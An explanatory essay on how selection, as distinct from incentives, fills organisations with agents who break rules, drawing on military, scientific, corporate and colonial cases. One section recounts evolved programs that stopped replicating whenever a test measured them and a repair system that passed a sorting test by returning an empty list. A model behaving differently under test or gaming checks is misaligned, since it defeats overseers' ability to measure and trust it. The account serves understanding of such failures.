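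Nozick discusses this sort of process later in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, when he compares ways of finding a good society. A filter's results depend on what it removes and on how the candidates arise. If better survivors lead to better new candidates, and the filter becomes stricter as the candidates improve, he expects the results to be very good. He adds that filters suit designers who don't know exactly what they want, since they only need to know what to reject. That is also a weakness, because "better" can only mean better at passing the filter. For example, a high command that rejects officers without victories has not specified how far past the limit the winners may go.

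### Sober and Neander on what selection explains

Sober's schoolroom example has a single filter, and he concluded that selection explains only the composition of a group. Nozick had made much the same argument ten years earlier, and had pointed out that explaining every member's trait would still not explain why the group has no other members.

In an exchange that began in 1988, the philosopher Karen Neander objected that Sober's conclusion reduces selection to a sieve with no creative part in evolution. The botanist Hugo de Vries had defended that view in the 1900s, on the grounds that a change must exist before selection can act on it. Neander replied that natural selection is cumulative, because what survives one round affects what can appear in the next. She concluded that selection helps explain why organisms with complex traits exist at all.

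Godfrey-Smith's chapter defends this position with a distinction adapted from Neander's. A distribution explanation takes the existing variants as given and accounts for how common each one is, while an origin explanation accounts for why any variants of a certain kind exist at all. Suppose a complete eye needs many genetic changes, and some animals have all but the last. If those animals are rare, the last mutation is unlikely to occur in one of them. Selection can make them common because their partial eyes are already useful, and the last mutation then has many more chances to complete an eye.

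The same reasoning applies to an officer who would conquer a whole province on his own authority. Suppose that only juniors trained by rule-breakers can become such officers, and that one in a hundred of them does. The chance that a group of 100 juniors includes at least one conqueror is about 10% if rule-breakers train ten of them, and about 59% if rule-breakers train 88. A quirk of training still produces the conqueror, but earlier promotions have made one about six times as likely.

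Godfrey-Smith sets out limits to this argument. If a new trait can arise in one step from any background, earlier selection does not make it more likely. If any trainer could produce a conqueror, one would be equally likely whomever the service had promoted. The number of suitable trainers also matters more than their share. If a service grew from 100 officers to 880 with no selection, and rule-breakers stayed at 10%, 88 juniors would have rule-breaking trainers and the chance of a conqueror would be the same 59%.

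Selection can therefore help explain why such individuals exist only if it is repeated. A board that meets once can only promote a conqueror who is already there, and Sober's account is complete for that case. When promotion and training continue over several generations, Neander is right that selection helps explain why the service has any conquerors. Godfrey-Smith mentions that the ancient philosophers Empedocles and Lucretius imagined a single period in which all sorts of creatures appeared and the monsters then died out. Because their theories included only one round of selection, selection could not help produce anything new.

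Some of the disagreement is about the word "selection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry distinguishes a narrow usage, which refers to one part of Darwin's process, from a "capacious" usage, which covers the whole cycle, including variation and inheritance. De Vries's objection is correct on the narrow usage, since sorting alone creates nothing, but it doesn't apply to the capacious one.

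The two sides also disagree less than they first appear to. Birch notes that the negative view concerns only the traits of particular individuals, and is compatible with selection explaining how a type of trait arises in a population. Sober defended the negative view against Neander in 1995 by comparing selection to his sweet tooth, which explains why he orders dessert, and so why the waiter brings him one, but not why he gets cake rather than ice cream. He argued that past selection may explain why an organism exists without explaining why it has one trait rather than another.

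Repetition doesn't settle this remaining question. Sober's dessert argument applies equally after one round of selection or a thousand, and Birch's objection about the dark moth requires only one generation of parents. An inquiry into why a service has any officers who would seize a province without being told to should therefore go back through decades of promotions. To explain why one colonel seized one province, Sober would start with how that colonel was trained, and Birch would also ask who had promoted the trainer.

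## Why selection can produce rule-breakers who intend nothing

None of the three conditions for selection requires an agent to intend to break a rule. Rule-breaking spreads if agents differ in how often they break a rule, breaking it raises the result the principal measures, and that result determines which agents the principal keeps and copies.

None of these premises concerns what an agent knows or wants. An officer's reasons for crossing a river affect the outcome only if they change how often the officer crosses or how often crossing leads to victory. Suppose that five of the ten rule-breakers among the hundred officers knowingly exceed their orders, while the other five misread maps and teach their trainees to misread them too. If both kinds succeed 40% of the time, both spread at the same rate. By the third round, rule-breakers receive 88% of the promotions, and half of those rule-breakers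 don't know they are breaking a rule.

The argument is consistent with some successful rule-breakers acting deliberately, and selection can favour those who do. Suppose officers who knowingly exceed their orders choose their moment better and succeed 60% of the time, while those who exceed them by misreading a map succeed 20% of the time. If the two groups start out equal in number, deliberate rule-breakers outnumber the others among those promoted by 3 to 1 after one round and 27 to 1 after three. A court that punishes only wilful disobedience has the opposite effect, because it removes officers who understood the order and leaves those who didn't.

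### Alchian's firms

The economist Armen Alchian made the argument for firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Textbooks assumed that firms maximise profits, and critics objected that no manager knows enough to do so. Alchian replied that economists could do without the assumption, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking.

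In Alchian's example, travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be later, although none of the travellers knew. If somebody moves the petrol to a different road, the traffic shifts there too, without any traveller changing route. The travellers who are still moving were lucky, though onlookers might call them wise or far-sighted. In Alchian's phrase, the environment has "adopted" the survivors, though they appear to have adapted to it.

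A second example shows why an inquiry may not be able to settle the matter by asking people. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman truthfully tells an interviewer that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. An economist who relied on the interviews would wrongly conclude that wages had made no difference. In the same way, officers could truthfully say that they never changed their conduct to win promotion, even if promotion had filled the service with rule-breakers.

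Alchian also noticed that the result of an action affects how people later describe it. People who depart from the usual rules are called innovators if they succeed and reckless violators if they fail. Praise for a victorious general's boldness may therefore reflect the victory rather than the general's motives.

Alchian argued that motivation and foresight are sufficient for success but not necessary. He did not deny that firms pursue profit, and much of his article is about firms that deliberately copy successful rivals. Such copying is an incentive effect, but a firm that copies badly may pick up a new feature by accident, and that feature may be part of the reason it succeeds.

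Later economists used the argument to defend a stronger conclusion, that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review the research and find that this conclusion often fails. As Alchian knew, a firm can survive by doing better than its actual competitors, without being the best possible. A firm that maximises its expected profits may also pay so much to its owners that a run of losses bankrupts it. And which firms are most profitable depends on prices, which depend on which other firms have survived, so inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

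Breaking a rule may improve an agent's results while few agents do it, but stop helping once it is common. An officer who attacks without waiting for approval gains from surprise, but gains less after the enemy has learned to expect such attacks. The premise that rule-breaking improves results has to hold in every round of selection, and a victory in the first round doesn't guarantee that.

### A hundred laboratories that never cheat

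Alchian gave no equations, but Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a computer model of the same kind of process in research. They wanted to know why scientists keep using weak methods, such as studies with too few participants, after decades of warnings from statisticians. Their model has 100 laboratories, and they assume that the people in them "never cheat".

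Each laboratory tests hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. It publishes a new finding only when the test comes out positive. Two numbers describe its methods. Power, W, is the chance that it detects a true hypothesis. Effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and represents the care it takes to avoid false positives, which are tests that support a false hypothesis. Careful work is slow, so the chance that a laboratory begins a study in any time step is

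h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e

and its false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

All laboratories begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The equations then give the following results at three levels of effort, if nobody repeats anyone else's studies:

| Effort | Studies begun per time step | False-positive rate | Studies with a positive result | Papers per time step | Papers that are wrong |
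|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 5% | 12.5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 26% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 68% | 0.68 | 88% |

A laboratory that makes the least effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as one that is as careful as all the laboratories were at the start. It begins 1.6 times as many studies, but most of its advantage comes from getting positive results in a much larger share of its tests.

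At the end of each time step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then picks another ten at random, finds the one with the most credit from its publications, and adds a new laboratory with the same methods. This represents a successful scientist's students founding their own laboratories. In about one copy in a hundred, the new laboratory's effort differs from its parent's, usually by about a point in either direction. No laboratory ever changes its own effort, so the model cannot produce an incentive effect.

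Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million time steps and averaged 50 runs. Effort fell almost to the minimum, and the false-positive rate rose as it did. In separate runs, they fixed effort and let power vary. Power rose until the laboratories found support for every hypothesis they tested, an outcome Smaldino and McElreath call unrealistic.

The model is informative about the direction of change but not its speed. It replaces one laboratory in each time step, so a million steps is about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, far longer than science has existed. But real laboratories differ by much more than the small random changes in the model, so selection could act faster in practice.

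Nobody told these laboratories to keep their effort at 75, so careless method breaches a norm of science rather than an order. The same argument applies to orders when obeying them takes time or reduces successes. Suppose officers must get written approval before each attack. Those who skip this step attack more often, like the laboratories that begin more studies, and more of their attacks succeed because the enemy is unprepared. But an order is written down, so an officer is more likely to know about it than a scientist is to know about a flaw in a method.

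### Why replication and punishment did not stop the decline

Replication, which means repeating a published study to see whether the result holds, slowed the fall in effort in Smaldino and McElreath's simulations but did not stop it. They made conditions very favourable to this remedy. Journals accepted every replication, whatever it found, and a replication earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit the finding had earned. They compared runs in which replications made up none, a quarter or half of all studies, and effort eventually reached its minimum even when half were replications.

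A simpler version of the program, with no copying, helps explain why. Half of its laboratories worked at an effort of 75 and half at 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but the highest scores still belonged to careless laboratories that had escaped a failed replication. The full program copies the best of ten laboratories, so the average hardly matters. If five of the ten are careless and each has an 80% chance of a failed replication, there is still a 67% chance that at least one escapes, and it will probably have the longest list of papers.

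This result may depend on a harsh rule for copying. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) tested a gentler rule in a later version of the model. Under that rule, any laboratory could become a parent, with a probability proportional to its number of papers, and the results were only marginally less dramatic. But both copying rules counted only papers, so the comparison doesn't show whether a heavy penalty would work better under the gentler rule. It might, since the average would then matter more.

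Replication has another weakness in the model, because the same laboratories produce the findings and replicate them, with the same methods. When all laboratories work at an effort of 75, the equations give a failure rate of about 47% for first attempts to replicate a new finding. At an effort of 1, the rate is only about 32%, although far more of the findings are wrong, because careless replications often support false findings. The penalty for a failed replication is therefore applied less often when more laboratories have published false findings. Careful laboratories are also penalized, since a replication with a power of 0.8 misses a true effect one time in five.

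One part of the 2016 article was mistaken. Smaldino and McElreath had also let the laboratories' replication rates vary and pass to their successors, and reported that the rates rose slowly from 1% to about 8%. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to rewrite the model from its published description. The attempt began independently, and Smaldino and McElreath joined it only later. It uncovered a coding error in the original program, which always used the replication rate that laboratories started with, so later changes in the rate had no effect.

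With the error corrected, replication reached nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 time steps and then declined again. The payoffs explain both the rise and the decline. Leaving aside bonuses and penalties, a replication always earns 0.5, whereas a new study earns 0.125 on average at an effort of 75 and 0.68 at an effort of 1. Replication therefore earned more at first. But a quick replication earned as much as a careful one, so effort kept falling, and eventually careless new studies earned more than replications.

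In a correction to the article, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) accepted the finding and said their conclusions stood. That seems right. In the runs where half of all studies were replications, every laboratory kept its starting rate, so those runs did not depend on the faulty code. Kohrt and colleagues also got the same pattern when they repeated them.

### How far the model fits real science

Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. This did not improve over the five decades, so something was evidently counteracting the statisticians' advice. But power stayed flat, whereas the model predicts that methods get worse. Scientists who deliberately ran small studies to publish more would produce the same flat trend. Smaldino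 and McElreath think the truth is probably a mixture of selection and deliberate choice, but say the evidence is insufficient to tell.

Psychologists' common misunderstandings of statistics tend to make positive results more likely, and misunderstandings that hurt careers are much rarer. This is some evidence for selection, since we would expect the same pattern if people whose misunderstandings hurt their careers had left the profession. It isn't conclusive, because scientists also have less reason to look for a mistake that keeps producing publishable results.

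Another piece of their evidence has weakened. They cited a rise in the average number of papers by evolutionary biologists hired as junior researchers at the French research agency CNRS, from 12.5 in 2005 to 22 in 2013. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) examined such growth among early-career researchers at Western institutions in five fields. Those who began publishing in 2011–2014 had 22% to 46% more papers after ten years than those who began in 1996–1999, but the number of authors per paper had also risen by 39% to 62%. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the change in output ranged from a 9% fall in the life sciences to an 8% rise in chemistry and materials science, and the rise disappeared under other reasonable analyses.

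Longer lists of papers are therefore poor evidence that scientists are cutting corners. Selection may still be occurring, since committees that count papers would favour researchers who join many large teams, even if those researchers didn't plan it, but joining teams need not make anyone's methods worse. The model is much better evidence that the argument is sound than that science has actually developed that way.

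### Programs that behaved differently under test

Unlike scientists, the agents in an older experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria had no intentions. They were digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment.

Ofria was studying how such programs cope with high rates of mutation. Organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and Ofria wanted to keep such improvements from confusing the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

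Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. The system kept them because they appeared not to reproduce. Outside the test, they copied themselves faster than their parents had.

Ofria then changed the test so that it supplied the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds continued to rise. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then copy itself faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing, during the experiment, any organism that would otherwise have out-copied its ancestors.

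Ofria's organisms evolved to copy slowly when tested, without intending to deceive anyone. If a factory slowed its machines whenever an inspector visited, people would reasonably suspect the manager of deceit, but these organisms were simple programs that random errors had altered. The errors produced many kinds of organism, the test deleted those that copied quickly while it was measuring them, and the survivors passed on the traits that had let them survive. Lehman and colleagues' description of the organisms as "playing dead" is a metaphor.

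The case is an anecdote that Lehman and colleagues picked, along with 31 others, from 90 submissions for a collection of surprises, so it can't show how often selection produces this kind of behaviour. But one clear case is enough to refute the claim that behaviour which changes under inspection must come from an agent that wants to avoid detection.

### Intentions in the first rule-breaker and in the selector

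Even if most rule-breakers intend nothing, the first may have broken the rule on purpose. Smaldino and McElreath accept that tricks for raising one's measured success "may be invented by cheaters" and still spread through their consequences. For example, a general might knowingly ignore an order to stop at a river, and his aides might learn from him that good officers don't stop at rivers. The general's defiance explains where the practice came from, but it doesn't make the aides defiant unless he also told them about the order.

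The first case of rule-breaking doesn't have to be deliberate either. Alchian's firms could innovate by copying badly, and random errors supplied every new trait in Ofria's organisms. Deliberate invention probably matters most for speed, because someone looking for a profitable violation may find one long before an accident would produce it. One inventor is enough if the results are good and others copy the method.

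Another objection is that whoever does the selecting may intend the outcome. Wu and colleagues describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which a company wants scientists to believe something false. Without bribing anyone, the company funds scientists whose methods already tend to produce the results it likes. The money makes them more productive and helps them pass their methods on to new scientists. Holman and Bruner connect this to the approval of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In such a case the company intends the outcome, which changes who deserves the blame. But the scientists can be entirely sincere, so it is still true that selection can produce rule-breakers who don't intend to break any rules.

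More often, the people doing the selecting get something different from what they want. Lehman and colleagues describe an example involving GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving altered versions of it and favouring those that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. The researchers wanted a program that sorted lists, so their intentions explain why they tested for sorting but not why the program returned an empty list.

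If scientists realise which results the company pays for, some may start to aim for them, which adds an incentive effect to the selection effect. The selectors may also adapt to the agents. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) models a population of research authors and a population of evaluators, both of which adapt, and works out when the evaluators' choices reinforce what the authors do.

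### Whether unknowing conduct is rule-breaking

The argument uses "rule-breaking" in its ordinary sense, although some readers will feel that nobody can break a rule without knowing it. A driver who misses a sign and does 50 in a 30 zone has broken the speed limit, and the driver's ignorance affects only how harshly others should judge the offence.

The objection is stronger against the digital organisms. Ofria never gave them a rule, and they could not have understood one. They violated a condition in his experimental design, much as a sagging bridge violates its specification, and "rule-breaking" describes this only loosely. The term fits better when an agent received the rule in a form it could use, as an officer does with written orders, and failed to follow it because of misreading or bad training.

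Someone who rejects the word "rule-breaking" can substitute "non-compliance" throughout without changing the argument's premises or conclusion. A high command that wanted its columns to stay behind a river has the same problem whether they crossed it knowingly or by mistake.

### Elster's demand for a feedback loop

The claim that a service is full of rule-breakers because rule-breaking wins battles explains a practice by its consequences. The social theorist Jon Elster criticised such explanations in a debate about Marxism in the early 1980s. Marxist writers had explained institutions by their benefits to the ruling class, often without saying how those benefits kept the institutions going. Elster insisted that such an explanation must identify a feedback loop, in which the practice has an effect that causes the practice to continue. He accepted explanations by consequences in biology, where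 natural selection provides the loop, but doubted that anything comparable operates generally in society.

Selection could explain why officers keep exceeding orders if doing so wins battles, victories lead to promotion, and promoted officers train juniors to act the same way. If any of these links is missing, the explanation fails. In a service that promotes strictly by seniority, exceeding orders might still win battles, but the victories would not explain why the practice lasts, at least not through promotion.

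Smaldino and McElreath's model fully meets Elster's demand, because its program specifies every link in the loop. The demand is harder to meet for real science. Students learn methods from their supervisors, but the claim that hiring committees mainly count papers rests largely on anecdotes, and the model can't show that careless laboratories in the real world place more of their students in jobs. Ofria's organisms are a better case, because the experiment itself contained the whole loop and replication speeds stopped rising once Ofria broke it.

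The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marxist explanations against Elster, replied that there can be good evidence that a practice lasts because of its effects before anyone has found the mechanism. This is a fair point about explanation in general, since people knew that wings were for flying long before Darwin. It helps less with rule-breaking because incentives also form a feedback loop, so evidence that rule-breaking persists because it wins battles would fit either selection or incentives.

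## How the two effects are measured separately

If officers exceed their orders more often after a service starts giving medals for victories, the cause could be either an incentive effect or a selection effect. Economists who study pay have the same problem. When better-paid workers produce more, they may be working harder, or the pay may have attracted better workers (Guiteras and Jack, 2014, *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*). To tell which, researchers have to follow individual workers or vary who joins separately from what they earn.

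### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a group's average into two parts. For rule-breaking, it reads

change in share = cov(w, z) / w̄ + avg(w × d) / w̄

Here z is a member's conduct at the start, which is 1 for a rule-breaker and 0 for anyone else, so the average of z is the share of rule-breakers. The variable w is the number of places a member fills in the later group. It is 0 for an officer who leaves, 1 for one who stays, and more for one whose trainees take several posts, and its average is w̄. The variable d is the conduct in those later places minus the member's own conduct at the start, so it is 1 for an obedient officer who stays and begins to break rules.

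The part with cov(w, z) is the selection term. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when rule-breakers fill more places than other members do. The part with d is the change term, which adds up the changes within members, or between members and their successors, weighted by the number of places each member fills. Dividing by w̄ adjusts for growth or shrinkage of the group.

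In the example of the hundred officers, the service promotes four of the ten rule-breakers and nine of the other 90, and no officer's behavior changes. In a variant, the service keeps all 100 officers, but 21 of the 90 obedient ones begin to exceed their orders.

| | Promotion only | Changed conduct only |
|---|---|---|
| Officers in the later group | 13 | 100 |
| Average places filled, w̄ | 0.13 | 1 |
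| cov(w, z) | 0.04 − 0.13 × 0.10 = 0.027 | 0.10 − 1 × 0.10 = 0 |
| Selection term | 0.027 / 0.13 = 0.21 | 0 |
| Change term | 0 | 0.21 |
| Final share of rule-breakers | 31% | 31% |

### Where the split misleads

The change term combines the effect of incentives with the effects of bad maps, a new training course, and habits that pass unreliably from trainer to trainee. The equation is true by arithmetic for any set of figures, so a positive selection term doesn't show that breaking rules helped anyone win promotion.

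Promotions can also cause a rise that the selection term misses. Suppose the 21 officers changed because they saw high command promote four disobedient captains. Nobody joined or left the service, so its selection term is zero and the change term accounts for the whole rise. This classification is correct, because the 21 were responding to a reward. But if high command took the zero to mean that its promotions were harmless, it would keep promoting disobedient captains.

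The split also depends on when an inspector records each officer's conduct. Suppose that 21 obedient officers begin to exceed their orders as soon as they hear that victories bring promotion, and then succeed 40% of the time, like the original ten. The other 69 succeed 10% of the time. On average the board promotes 19.3 officers, of whom 12.4 are rule-breakers, so the rule-breakers' share rises 54 points, from 10% to 64%. Two inspectors could both apply the equation correctly and still divide this rise differently. One who recorded conduct only before the news would attribute 11 points to selection and the rest to changed conduct, while one who recorded it again just before the board met would attribute 33 points to selection and 21 to changed conduct.

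### The same workers before and after a change in pay

Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates during 1994 and 1995. It paid them about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) used monthly records of 3,707 installers, most of whom worked under both systems.

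Lazear expected both a selection effect and an incentive effect. Under an hourly wage, fast and slow installers earn the same, so the fastest may earn more elsewhere. A piece rate gives them a reason to stay, while the pay guarantee keeps the job about as attractive to the slowest as it was before.

After allowing for the month and year, Lazear found that log output was 0.36 higher under piece rates. The figure fell to 0.20 when the analysis gave each worker a separate baseline, so that it compared the same person's output under the two systems. Lazear attributes five-ninths of the gain to incentives. The remaining four-ninths may not all be selection, because Safelite introduced the piece rates gradually. If it started with its best workers, the 0.36 would be too high for a reason unrelated to pay.

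The 1996 working paper describes these results as gains of 36% and 20%, but the abstract of the published version, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), gives the gain in output per worker as 44%. The discrepancy is probably a matter of units. A difference of 0.36 in natural logarithms is a rise of about 43%, and a coefficient of 0.364 would round to 0.36 and give 44%. On the same conversion, the gain for a given worker is about 22%. So the 44% figure includes selection, and anyone who quotes it as the effect of incentives roughly doubles that effect. (Average output also rose by 20% before any adjustment, from 2.69 to 3.23 pieces of glass a day. The match with the 0.20 is a coincidence, because that comparison makes no allowance for the season or for who was working.)

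The answer was different for sick leave at the same firm. Average paid sick time fell by almost 60%, from 0.60 to 0.25 hours a month, but the fall almost vanished when Lazear looked at changes within individual workers. People who took a lot of sick leave had left, and Safelite had hired people who took little. Lazear still suggests in his conclusion that sick leave fell because piece rates make a day off more expensive, but that explanation doesn't fit the within-worker result.

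Turnover rose after the switch for everyone except the most productive installers, which is further evidence of selection. New recruits were slightly slower than existing installers, at 3.00 pieces a day against 3.17, but they had much less experience, and Lazear infers that they were faster for their level of experience.

A same-worker comparison covers only people who worked under both systems. If the installers who stayed were the ones who could speed up most, the 22% estimate overstates how much piece rates would have raised the original workforce's productivity.

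### Random pay for people who had named their price

Company records can't show who would have applied at a different rate of pay, so Guiteras and Jack (2017), in *Productivity in piece-rate labor markets*, ran an experiment in twelve villages in rural Malawi to find out. Each person named the lowest piece rate they would accept for a day of sorting beans. The researchers then drew a rate at random. People whose minimum was no higher than the drawn rate got the work at that rate, and the others got no work. Naming a rate above their true minimum could not raise anyone's pay but could lose them a job they wanted, so people had good reason to answer truthfully.

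Among workers who had named the same minimum acceptable pay, only chance determined who earned more, so any resulting difference in output is an incentive effect. Among workers who received the same pay, a difference in output between those with high and low minimums is a selection effect, because a higher rate would attract the people with high minimums.

Workers sorted more beans when paid higher rates, and incentives accounted for the entire gain. Higher rates attracted slightly less productive workers, though Guiteras and Jack describe this difference as small and not very robust. The difference appeared only among men, perhaps because the other jobs open to them rewarded different skills.

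The Malawi result is compatible with the Safelite result because Safelite changed the type of pay, while the Malawi experiment varied the amount of one type. *Performance Pay and Multidimensional Sorting* (Dohmen and Falk, 2011) compared fixed with variable pay in a laboratory. Sorting had a large effect there too, accounting for most of the difference in output. The Malawi experiment also measured selection only among people who turned up that day.

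Its test of carelessness is closer to rule-breaking. The researchers told a random group of workers that they would check the sorting and pay less for poor work. These workers sorted more accurately but more slowly. They did not ask for higher pay, and the checks had no measurable effect on the quality of workers willing to take the job, so the gain in accuracy was an incentive effect.

The same two-stage design works for broken promises, such as loan defaults. In a South African experiment that Guiteras and Jack cite, Karlan and Zinman randomly varied the interest rate on loans both before and after people accepted an offer. When borrowers accepted at different rates but paid the same rate, differences in how often they defaulted reflect who accepted. When they accepted at the same rate but paid different rates, the differences reflect what they owed.

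### Colonial governors and their ministers

Historians cannot randomise incentives, but sometimes an agent's incentives change while he stays in the same post. Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, studied such changes among the 456 governors who ran British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, appointed governors at will. Governors served six-year terms and ministers lasted about three years, so partway through his term a governor could find himself working for a distant relative or a man from his old school. Xu counted a governor and a minister as connected if they shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, had both attended Eton, or had both attended Oxford or Cambridge.

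Before 1930, the same governor earned about 10% more while connected to the minister than while unconnected. Salaries were tied to posts, and the gain came from moves to larger colonies, since a governor who stayed in one colony earned no more when connected. This is a selection effect because connections influenced who held the best posts.

To measure performance, Xu compared the revenue that the same governor raised in the same colony in connected and unconnected years. In Xu's model, the difference is

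θ × β × (V₁ − V₀)

where θ is the governor's ability, β is how much he values the future, and V₁ and V₀ are how much extra revenue improves his prospects when he is connected and when he is not. If a friend in London will promote him anyway, V₁ is smaller than V₀ and he makes less effort. Connected governors did raise 4% less revenue a year, and they granted more exemptions from import duties. Both the salary gap and the revenue gap disappeared after 1930, when an independent board took over the selection of governors.

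Only 15% of appointments included a change in connection, so the 4% figure depends on fairly few governors. The figure would be misleading if connected governors had stayed longer when revenue was falling, but Xu found no significant difference in how often they left.

When two different governors hold the same post, the expected difference in revenue becomes

κ × m × (θ₁ − θ₀) + β × (θ₁V₁ − θ₀V₀)

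where m is the size of the colony and κ is how much ability matters in a larger one. The first part is selection, since a minister who favours friends may appoint a less able man. The second is effort, but it also contains ability, because abler governors respond more strongly to the same prospects. A bad appointment therefore changes both parts.

Xu estimated the combined effect by using the six-year rule to predict which colonies would get connected governors for reasons unrelated to the colony. Each extra year under a connected appointment lowered revenue growth over the appointment by 13 percentage points. Xu takes this as evidence of selection on top of incentives, which seems plausible. But subtracting 4 from 13 would not give the size of the selection effect, because the 4 is a yearly level and the 13 is growth over a whole appointment.

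### Dishonesty and public service

Sorting beans and raising revenue don't involve breaking rules, so several researchers have studied dishonesty directly by giving people with different career plans the same chance to cheat for the same money. Because everyone has the same incentive, differences in cheating reflect the people rather than the job.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, paying them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34% reported totals that only 1% of honest students would reach. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

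The researchers also gave the task to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and a colleague had checked at random over two years for another experiment. Nurses whose totals were above the median were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent, which is some evidence that the dice game reflects conduct at work. The nurses cheated much less than the students, with about 9% above the same threshold. The two groups are too different for a fair comparison, but people who want government jobs may differ from those who get them.

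In Denmark, by contrast, students who wanted to work in public administration tended to be more honest. For *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2015), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues asked students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen to guess dice rolls and report each guess after seeing the roll. Between 17% and 23% cheated almost every time, while 14% to 17% hardly cheated at all. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

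Hanna and Wang's model suggests why the direction might differ. A student applies for a government job if

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

where k is the government salary, f(A) is what the student's ability would earn in a private firm, and g is the value the student gets from serving the public (P) and from cheating in office (C). Where officials can take bribes easily, g is larger for dishonest students and more of them apply. Denmark has very little corruption, and its public sector pays less than private firms. Barfort and colleagues found that dishonest students cared more about pay, and their answers to hypothetical questions implied that higher government salaries would attract more of them. Two countries are too few to establish that corruption explains the difference, but it is clear that public service doesn't attract dishonest people everywhere.

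Both studies measured what students wanted, whereas Liu, Peng and Wang (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples*, examined actual careers in China. They ran plagiarism software on 521,546 graduate dissertations and found that 19% of public officials had copied more than 15% of their text, the usual limit for getting a degree, compared with 14% of people in the private sector. Officials over the limit were also promoted 10–15% faster than others with similar experience and education. If every promotion favoured them by that ratio, they would make up 27–32% of officials who had been promoted five times.

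Judges who had plagiarised gave well-connected litigants more favourable rulings than other judges did in similar cases, which courts assigned roughly at random. But the judges who had plagiarised also responded to incentives. The difference shrank when courts broadcast trials live, presumably because the public was watching.

New judges whose senior mentor was a plagiarist gradually came to rule as the mentor did. If the new judges already count as members of the court, this shift belongs in the change term of the Price equation, even though the court could have prevented it by choosing a different mentor.

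### Signs of each effect and the data needed to see them

| What to examine | Sign of an incentive effect | Sign of a selection effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who were there before and after the reward changed | They break rules more often than before | They break rules as often as before |
| Agents who left | They broke rules about as often as those who stayed | They broke rules less often than those who stayed |
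| New agents' earlier records | They resemble those of previous recruits | They already show more rule-breaking |
| Agents who move to a post with different rewards | Their conduct changes | Their conduct stays the same |
| The period after the reward ends | The same agents soon break fewer rules | Rule-breaking continues until those agents leave |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. The speed of a change can mislead, because a mass dismissal changes a group overnight, while agents who learn from reward may take years to change. At Safelite, the gain in output grew with time on piece rates, which may mean that installers were learning to work faster or that slow ones were leaving. The spread of results is also a poor guide, because output varied more between installers after the switch, and Lazear's theory predicts this from either effect.

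The most useful data are records that track the same named agents before and after a change in incentives whose date is known. The Colombian study lacked such records because few commanders served at both ranks. To measure selection, researchers also need records of the agents who left, failed or were never promoted. If the records cover only generals, researchers cannot tell whether captains who were never promoted exceeded their orders just as often.

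The records must also cover violations that nobody noticed at the time. Otherwise an agent's later career may reflect the punishment rather than the conduct, and a service may appear more disobedient because its inspectors are stricter. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem because Chinese universities had to publish dissertations, many of them written before good plagiarism software existed. The researchers could therefore check people who had never been caught, using work that most had finished before their careers began.

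## Officers who exceeded orders on colonial frontiers

Colonial officers sometimes conquered whole territories without permission. In *Patterns of Inadvertent Expansion, 1816–2014*, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson (2024) tried to find every occasion on which a great power took foreign territory by coercion and meant to keep it. He found 258, and could establish who had made the decision in 251 of them. In 55 of those 251 (22%), people on the spot planned and carried out the acquisition without authority from the head of government or the responsible ministers. Britain accounts for 20 of the 55 and France for 19.

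Anderson calls these acquisitions inadvertent because the government in the capital did not intend them, although the people who carried them out did. The 22% includes more than the conquests in which an officer disobeyed direct orders. It also counts acquisitions by officers who had no orders and by traders such as Adolph Lüderitz, who annexed land in what is now Namibia before the German government had authorised it.

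### Weak control and the telegraph

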